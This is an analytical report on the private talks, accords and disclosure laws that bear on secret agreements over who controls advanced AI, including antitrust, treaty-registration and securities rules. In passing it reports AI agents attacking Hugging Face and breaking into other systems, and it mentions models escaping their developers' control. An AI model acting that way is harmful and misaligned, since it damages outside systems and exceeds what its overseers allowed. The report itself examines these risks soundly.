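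Enforcement also differs. Microsoft and OpenAI had a written contract and both had experienced lawyers, so they could have taken a dispute to court, whereas two rivals with a secret letter probably could not. Even so, Microsoft and OpenAI chose to remove the trigger instead of letting anyone rule on it.

The same records do contain two hints about relations between rivals. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. Microsoft was one of the few companies rich enough to compete with OpenAI, so the two had in effect agreed that one potential developer of AGI would hold back while the other went ahead. In their October announcement, they mentioned this restriction only to say that it was being lifted. An agreement between an investor and a laboratory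 can therefore also be an agreement between competitors, even if neither describes it that way.

The other hint comes from the trial exhibits. Gold and Delouya mention text messages in which Musk, who by then had his own AI company, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, discussed possibly trying to buy OpenAI together. The messages show that the heads of two rival AI companies privately discussed joint control of a leading competitor. They don't show an agreement, and nothing came of the idea. The public learned of the discussion only because Musk had sued over something else.

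## Reporting from 2026: private talks among developers and between governments

In 2026 rival AI developers held private talks with one another, and so did the American and Chinese governments. There is no public evidence that any of these talks dealt with control after the transition. But the parties were direct competitors, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft when they signed their contract, so the reporting is a better guide than that contract to how a pact between rivals might begin and how soon outsiders would hear of it.

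### The developers' talks

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a proposal for a US-led standards body for AI. It could be a public-private partnership, or an industry body under federal oversight like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Discussions between the companies were not public, but an OpenAI spokesperson later told CNBC that they had been going on since the proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

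The Information reported the talks before OpenAI confirmed them. Altman also hinted in an interview that he was talking privately with other AI leaders. According to Business Today, he told OpenAI's staff that a standards body would have to go ahead without relying on the government to lead it.

On September 12, Amodei published his essay proposing three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

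Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, replied about an hour later that "Dario is right." According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., nine hours after the essay appeared. Berkowitz also quotes Amodei's warning that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

It is unclear whether the four men had coordinated their statements. Three of their companies had been talking for weeks, so Altman and Hassabis may have known what Amodei would propose. But all four were also reacting to the same events, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The replies also contained few commitments. Altman promised to copy the embedded evaluators, while Hassabis said the details needed working through. Berkowitz wondered whether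 they agreed on what "slow" meant.

On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the talks as apparently about safety cooperation, not a broader deal to slow or halt development. But the companies had published no joint text, and Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that they had not said whether the talks covered a joint pause or a timetable for slowing down.

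### Buist v. Anthropic

Three days after Lehane's briefing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They accused the companies of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade." A violation requires an agreement between separate parties, though it can be informal. A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1, and neither do several companies that independently reach the same decision. The agreement must also restrain competition unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

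The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They cite Amodei's view that a waiver would be needed as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. As evidence of intent, they cite Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one.

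The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone. He objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies.

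The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement existed. "I agree with Dario" is an opinion about what the industry should do and does not commit OpenAI to any particular pace. Evidence that the private talks covered pace would help the plaintiffs much more than the public posts do.

If the subscribers won, the court would triple their damages. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 less a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

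None of the four companies immediately commented on the suit. OpenAI had already said that it considered its safety talks lawful. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let it separate. By early December there was no reported ruling on whether the companies had made an agreement.

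If the case continues, the plaintiffs could ask for the companies' internal records of the talks. Private messages could then become public, as they did in Musk's suit against OpenAI. These could include what three rivals said to each other in the summer of 2026.

The suit also gives developers a reason to say less in public. Section 1 also covers secret agreements, and hiding one would look bad in court, but plaintiffs can't quote a letter they haven't seen. The imaginary letter would probably be harder to defend than a shared safety standard, because it would let one competitor veto another's product.

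### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between the companies or at least enabling them. It would not need to take part, but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Miller (2026) interprets this waiver as permission for competing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

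Lehane replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety. He said companies in other industries, such as airlines, have long helped each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they may have had different conversations in mind. One developer can warn another about a security flaw without either having to release less or improve its models more slowly, whereas agreeing on a slower schedule would require both to do so. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such deals, warns that a pacing agreement could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover such an agreement only in part. The firm also lists directors'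 duties to shareholders as a legal risk. A chief executive who secretly promised a rival a veto would face that risk too.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable mentions a report that Congress was adding the proposal to the annual defense bill. The exemption would support cooperation of the kind Lehane already considers legal but, at least as described, would not cover joint limits on pace.

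Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said on the day of Lehane's briefing that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading developers would get to set rules for everyone else. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

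The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case most fully. It argues that new companies could not afford the regulation Amodei wants, and that METR, the nonprofit evaluator he cites as an example, has personal and financial ties to people at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

A voluntary slowdown by the leading developers would, by itself, give smaller competitors time to catch up. The critics' worry is more convincing if the leaders also write rules that everyone must follow. On the night the essay was published, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay was either a bid for regulatory capture or an election tactic.

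A waiver could make secret agreements more or less likely, depending on its conditions. If companies had to publish their agreements under it, they would have a legal way to cooperate openly. But if it let rivals talk in private without an official present, it would remove some of the legal risk that now discourages secret pacts. Signatories would also have less to fear from exposure, so the threat of it would do less to hold them to a pact.

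### The plan to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal agreement earlier in the year. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on September 21 that the two companies had discussed a contract to look for weaknesses in each other's models.

*오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes that report in detail. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with their lawyers to finalize a legally binding agreement. It would have let each company test the other's commercially available models through the ordinary developer interface, with a promise not to keep the other's data. The companies had run similar tests in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found. Both declined to comment on the new plan.

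Accounts differ on how the plan ended. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before the Hugging Face attack in July. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes negotiations as still under way in September, which is hard to reconcile with the original headline. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a podcast's summary of the reporting that says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons." The plan therefore reached the contract stage and probably lapsed, but the evidence that it lapsed is second-hand.

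Ehsan suggests reasons why either company might have walked away. A tester could use a rival's answers to train its own model, which may be why the draft barred the companies from keeping data. Each company would also have created a written record of the other's weaknesses. Musk, who proposed a similar peer-review scheme in September, said that a developer that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability, which he saw as a reason for developers to take the warnings seriously. A company's lawyers might object to signing because of that liability.

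The plan covered only models already on sale. A developer that built AGI would presumably have it for some time before selling it, so the contract would not have let its rival see the system that mattered most. Still, the two companies were willing to negotiate a binding contract and had lawyers draft one. They are evidently open to some formal agreements between rivals, though an agreement that gave away some control would be a much bigger step.

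### Agreements with the US government

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted all two pages of it online, including the signatures. Mascellino lists four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
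- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The only penalty for ignoring it would be embarrassment or the president's displeasure. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a company could fail an audit without the public finding out. The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense.

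They also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The published agreement therefore gives rivals a regular forum where they could also discuss other subjects, as some cartels did in trade associations.

By mid-October the White House and some leading companies had released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. In November Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

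The government's early-access agreements are less open than the accord. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024 to fit the administration's priorities. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

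The parties to the agreements, their purpose and the number of assessments are public, but it is unclear whether any of the text is. Outsiders therefore have no obvious way to check how long the center may keep a model, who else in government may see the results, or what changed when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated. These details may be routine, but, as with the unpublished White House framework, an agreement about testing can also give the government some control.

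The early-access agreements were voluntary, but a developer may not feel free to refuse. In March, two months before Anthropic's new deal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not loosen its restrictions on using its models in autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian." The dispute was over who would control the military's use of the model, and it became public because the two sides failed to agree. If Anthropic had quietly given in, outsiders might never have heard about it.

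### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers near San Francisco in 2023 and sent delegations to talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended the Swiss talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

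The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments. Officials told the newspaper that quiet discussions about an emergency channel had taken place before Trump's visit to China in May. The report came out the week of the visit, when the officials said the channel's form was still undecided.

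Some American experts quoted in the same article were skeptical. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described Americans who could not believe that China was focused on practical uses of AI and wondered whether this was a cover for an AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere." The newspaper reported that most insiders thought China's stated strategy was genuine.

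On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade.

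Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late on September 25, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The channel also had no start date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

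These gaps may reflect unfinished work rather than secrecy. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country would be one likely trigger. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which suggests that much of what passes through it will stay secret even if it works as planned.

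In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as due in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

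By early December, there was no clear public confirmation that the dialogue had met in November as planned. The two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent then disclosed their understanding about human control of military action. The presidents may have treated their own meeting as sufficient, the dialogue session may have been postponed, or officials may have met without announcing it.

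### How much came out, and how soon

| Contact | How it became public | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Press reports and OpenAI, within about two months | That they happened, and their general subject | Any joint text, and whether they covered a joint slowdown |
| OpenAI–Anthropic testing plan | Press report, at least several months after lawyers worked on it | The main terms of the draft | The draft itself, and why it apparently lapsed |
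| Early-access agreements | The Commerce Department announced them | The parties and the purpose | Possibly all of the text |
| White House accord | Trump posted it | The whole text | What the companies discuss at their regular meetings |
| US–China contacts before May | Officials told reporters, apparently within weeks | That they concerned an emergency channel | What each side proposed |
| US–China dialogue | The White House announced it | A short summary and Bessent's remarks | Triggers, staffing and the content of alerts |

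The talks among three developers became public within about two months, even though the companies published no joint text. The testing plan involved only two companies and took longer to become public. Several months passed between the lawyers' work and the first report, although a binding contract between the two rivals would have been major news. The testing plan is the best available comparison for a letter between two chief executives, and the delay in reporting it suggests that such a letter could stay secret longer than most of the 2026 talks did.

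The talks drew objections before their details were known. Ferguson criticized the idea of an exemption on the day OpenAI confirmed the talks, and the plaintiffs sued three days later, although the slowdown they objected to may never have been agreed. A secret pact on control would affect many more people than such a slowdown, so its exposure would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

These contacts are known to have covered testing, pace and dangerous incidents, which is only weak evidence that nobody discussed who would later control advanced AI. Suppose that control came up in one in five such contacts, and that reporters always learned of it when it did. There would still be about a 26% chance ($0.8^6$) that none of the six contacts in the table involved it. But reporters learned only the outlines of most of them, and the participants would have guarded a conversation about who would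 own AGI much more carefully than one about safety standards.

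## Legal texts: what must be disclosed and to whom

People who dislike an agreement can object before it takes effect, press for changes while it is in force, or punish whoever made it, but only if they learn of it in time. A legislature can forbid the imaginary letter if it learns of it before the transition, but if it learns afterwards, it may be facing a company that it can no longer control.

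### When a secret can be legitimate

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrets. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical, so a government must be able to announce its principle but doesn't have to do so. Kant's example is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbor whose land divides its territory. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it, which Kant takes as a sign that the plan is unjust.

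The letter fails this test if its principle is "we will settle who controls AGI before anyone can stop us." It might pass if the principle is "competitors may insure each other against losing." The result depends on how broadly the principle is stated, and Kant gives no rule for deciding that. Harmless secrets can also fail the test. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that failing the test counts against a principle only if people would have morally good reasons to resist it. Citizens who wanted a say over AGI would have such a reason, but a rival that hoped to win alone would not.

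Kant's test also becomes easier to pass as a party becomes more powerful. He argues that a ruler whom nobody can resist can safely announce that he will execute rebels. By the same reasoning, the winner of an AI race could safely announce almost any plan. The test is therefore most useful before the transition, while publicity could still stop the parties.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He thought some actions could be right only if they stayed secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A chief executive who believed a hidden pact would prevent a dangerous race could reason this way, but nobody outside the pact could check whether the executive was right.

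Thompson (1999) offers a more practical standard in *Democratic Secrecy*. Some policies a democracy wants will work only in secret, and such secrets can be justified if the public can judge the policy of keeping them. Congress could, for example, pass a law allowing classified agreements on AI, limiting their subjects and length, and naming the legislators who must see them. Voters could debate that law without reading any of the agreements. The unpublished White House framework partly meets this standard, since people know it exists and can argue about whether it should be secret. The letter does not meet it at all, because no public body decided that two chief executives may make such promises privately.

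### Article 102 and its weak sanction

The secret treaties of the First World War led to Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant, under which no new treaty would bind a member until the League had registered it. The League would then publish the treaty. President Woodrow Wilson contributed the provision that unregistered treaties would not be binding.

Donaldson describes how governments weakened this rule within a few years. In 1920 France and Belgium made a military accord and registered only the letters in which they approved it. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, concluded that his staff had to take the two governments' word that the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant. A year later, a committee of lawyers advised that states were not free to abandon an unregistered treaty, and proposed only that they be unable to invoke it before League bodies.

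Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement "as soon as possible," and the UN then publishes it. A state that fails to register an agreement may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. But the agreement is still valid, as the court confirmed in 1994, and the parties can take a dispute to a tribunal outside the UN or retaliate by suspending their own promises.

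The sanction in Article 102 would do little to discourage a secret agreement on AI. If the United States and China privately promised each other a veto, neither would expect to argue about it in open court. The sanction would also make the agreement slightly easier to break.

According to Donaldson, governments wanted secret treaties to keep an advantage over military or commercial rivals, calm financial markets, or avoid opposition from voters, colonies and allies. Some also wanted to hide that they were the junior partner. A government that accepted a minor role in another country's AGI project might have the same motive.

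In *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, Deeks draws on Donaldson's history to identify three ways lawyers helped with secret agreements. They argued for narrow readings of which agreements states had to register, put part of an agreement in a public text and the rest in secret "technical" documents, and drafted texts so that it was unclear whether they were binding.

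Deeks also finds that most known secret agreements made since 1945 complied with the UN's rules on force and human rights. An exception is the 1956 Protocol of Sèvres, which facilitated an Israeli attack on Egypt. She gives much of the credit to government lawyers, who are trained to avoid breaking the law and are almost always present when officials draft agreements. Agreements that are still secret may be worse. If lawyers are the main safeguard, a private conversation between two presidents would lack it.

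### What the US government must report

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but since the late 1930s well over 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements, which presidents make without asking the Senate. In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began to discover agreements on military aid and bases that Congress had known nothing about, as with the atomic agreements in the 1940s. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days of their taking effect.

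In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) tested whether the State Department had complied. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of the memos that accompany agreements sent to Congress, covering 1989 to 2017. They then compared the memos with two government databases and a private one. The private database owed much to Igor Kavass, a law librarian who had spent years collecting agreements that the government had not published. State Department lawyers told the researchers that they considered it more reliable than the department's own.

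Of 8,050 agreements from the period, 2,361 had no matching memo. The share without one was 17% for defense, 45% for finance and trade, and 49% for law enforcement. From a random sample of 92, Hathaway and colleagues judged that as many as half might have been exempt because they were Senate treaties, non-binding or trivial. Even so, the department should apparently have reported well over a thousand. The agreements without a memo included a 2014 security agreement that kept about 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan.

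Officials had not necessarily hidden these agreements from Congress. The State Department may have reported some of them and lost the memos, and a government lawyer said that someone had misfiled the one for Afghanistan. The study excluded classified agreements, which would be the closest comparison for a secret deal on AI. But it suggests that a legislature with a legal right to see agreements can still miss many of them. Congressional staff said they had no time to carefully review even the ones they received. None had checked whether the law cited in a memo authorized the agreement.

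In 2022 Congress strengthened the Act. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, the State Department must report each month to the leaders of both houses and to their foreign affairs committees. Each report must contain the text of every agreement the United States concluded in the previous month, including any side letters. The department must also publish most agreements within 120 days of their taking effect.

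*International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the department still missed many deadlines. The department reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. These figures cover only what it eventually reported.

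Late reporting has few consequences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an agreement remains valid even if officials break the reporting rules. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* notes that Congress has twice cut off money for unreported agreements, but each time only until it received the text. The paper suggests automatically withholding money from any agreement reported late, unless Congress votes to release it.

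Outsiders may have more success in court. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, sued the State Department for publishing agreements late or not at all. On August 31, 2026, a judge let most of the case proceed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The judge found that the publisher had been injured enough to sue because it was denied information that the law requires the government to publish. But this argument would not help anyone obtain a classified agreement, because the government has no duty to publish those.

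### Non-binding understandings and classified annexes

Before 2022, a president could avoid the Act by making a promise that was not legally binding. The Act now also covers non-binding instruments that are likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. Lawfare reports that 88 of the 311 items in GAO's audit were non-binding. The State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, so the law can apply to agreements about AI.

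A committee member can request the text of an instrument only after learning that it exists. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people the United States had deported. The State Department provided it the next month. The senator knew about the arrangement because the secretary of state had announced it.

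The law has three gaps that matter for AI. First, officials need not report a non-binding instrument that they make under the legal authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. According to the Cato Institute, scholars learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) reports that the department uses agreements and non-binding instruments to develop military systems with allies and exchange data, among other things. A joint project on military AI could easily be arranged through a non-binding instrument.

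Spoken promises are another gap. Officials must write down an oral agreement if it is legally binding, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act has no explicit rule of this kind for non-binding ones. The understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military action may fall into this gap if they never wrote it down. Bessent's description of it was vague, and federal rules normally treat vague undertakings as non-binding. A promise can therefore avoid the stricter rules for binding agreements if it is too imprecise to enforce easily.

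The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that civil servants who expect requests for their documents will talk about sensitive matters instead of writing about them. Stronger disclosure rules could then reduce the number of written promises but not the number of secret ones.

The third gap is that the Act applies only to agreements with foreign governments, international organizations and other foreign entities. It does not cover an understanding between the White House and an American AI company, even if the understanding would affect other countries more than most treaties do.

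The Act applies to classified agreements with foreign governments, but the State Department can send their text to Congress in a classified annex and need not publish it. Hathaway and colleagues found that committee lawyers had to make special arrangements to read classified reports in a secure room. If a president made a binding agreement with Britain on the control of AGI today, a few legislators should learn of it. They could question officials in closed hearings or try to change the law, but they would have trouble explaining why to voters.

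### Contracts that a listed company must disclose

A company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must file certain material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes them public. A contract is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business and some ordinary ones, such as a license on which the company depends. The company must usually announce a new agreement of this kind within four business days.

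A company may redact a term if the term is not material and the company treats it as confidential. It does not need permission in advance, but the SEC can ask to see the full text. A company could redact the price of computing power, for example, but it could not lawfully redact a clause that gave its rival a veto over AGI if that clause was material.

The clause would probably be material, even if AGI seemed unlikely. When an event is uncertain, American courts consider both its probability and its size. Suppose a company is worth 100 today, AGI would make it worth 1,000, and the letter would then cost it half of that. Even if the chance of AGI were only 5%, the expected loss would be 25, a quarter of the company's current value.

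But the four-day rule covers only legally enforceable agreements. If the letter is just an understanding between two chief executives, or if no court would uphold it, their lawyers could argue that the companies don't have to announce it. A company with no public shareholders or publicly traded debt generally has no duty to file its contracts.

These rules cover a company's formal structure better than its private agreements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect some of its directors and eventually a majority. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the threshold. A company that offers shares to the public has to file its charter and explain who can elect its directors, so investors should be able to see such terms. They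 would not necessarily see a private promise to a government about who may use the company's models.

If that promise was classified, the company would have to leave it out, because SEC rules forbid classified information in filings. The company would instead file a statement from the relevant agency, which might at least alert investors that a document was withheld.

### Broken public promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including companies that break their published promises. It has often brought such cases over privacy policies. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that would affect their choices as consumers.

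Suppose a developer advertises that no single company will ever control its AGI, and then secretly gives control to an investor. The FTC could argue that the advertisement was deceptive. The developer might reply that people subscribe to a chatbot because it is useful, not because of who will control its successors. Even if the FTC won, it usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can order the company to stop and fine it for disobeying.

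The law does much less to hold a company to a promise it never published. Nobody relied on the promise, so breaking it deceived no consumer. Not disclosing it is usually not deceptive either, unless the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. Investors have similarly limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main antifraud rule, though a half-truth can. A company that publishes nothing about who will control AGI is therefore safer under these laws than one that makes a public commitment and weakens it in private, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their definition of AGI.

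### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report problems if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may go to the authorities if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

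SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A letter that gave a rival a veto would not fit this definition by itself. If the letter also required the company to hide a dangerous test result, the law would probably protect a safety researcher who reported it. It would not cover an assistant who typed the letter, because managing safety risks is not an assistant's job. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but the assistant would need reason to think the letter was illegal.

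The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit have roughly an employee's access, so they can see models before release and examine how the company tests and uses them. Like most employees, they would not normally see the chief executive's private letters.

They might still notice the effects of a pact. An agreement to share weights would require someone to copy them, and an agreement to delay a training run would leave chips idle or doing something else. Evaluators who tested a model's behavior might discover that its developer had trained it to obey a particular person or agency. The letter's veto would leave no such traces until somebody used it. Evaluators who found something could help outsiders only if they had permission to publish it or a legal right to report it.

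Both safeguards are weaker against officials. SB 53 applies to AI developers, not federal agencies. Federal employees and contractors who know of a classified agreement can complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but they risk prosecution if they go to the press.

### Four versions of the same promise

If the first party to build AGI promises another party a veto over its use, the rules that apply depend on who makes the promise and in what form.

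| Form of the promise | Main disclosure rule | Who should find out | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed by the United States and China | Senate approval, the Case-Zablocki Act and Article 102 | The Senate, then the public | The president could make it a classified executive agreement, which only some legislators would see |
| Verbal understanding between the two presidents | The Case-Zablocki Act, if it is legally binding | Congressional leaders and two committees | The presidents could treat it as non-binding and never write it down |
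| Side letter between two AI companies | Securities law, if a company is listed and the letter is material | Investors and the public | The companies could be private, or the letter unenforceable |
| Classified contract between the US government and an American developer | Reporting to the defense or intelligence committees, depending on the program | A few legislators | The Case-Zablocki Act does not apply, and securities filings must omit classified terms |

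The parties can choose the form of agreement that suits them. Two presidents who wanted to hide a veto from Congress could agree to it orally instead of signing a treaty, but the loser would then have no text to show the winner's successor.

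## Expert judgement: scenarios, proposals and forecasts

Nobody has yet bargained over an imminent AGI, so any account of what developers and governments would do relies on judgement. A small group of researchers have written detailed scenarios of that period or drafted public agreements that could replace private ones. Many of them comment on each other's drafts, and one team wrote two of the scenarios, so their shared conclusions are weaker evidence than they would be if the researchers had worked independently.

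### Building AGI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, for fear that the public would turn against them, competitors would speed up or the government would shut them down. They could also tell fewer people than earlier secret projects did, because the AI would do much of the research.

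Secrecy of this kind favors private bargains with the few outsiders who have to know, above all the White House, but it would undermine a bargain between rivals. A winner that hid its system for nine months could ignore the imaginary letter during that time, because the loser would not know that the promise had taken effect.

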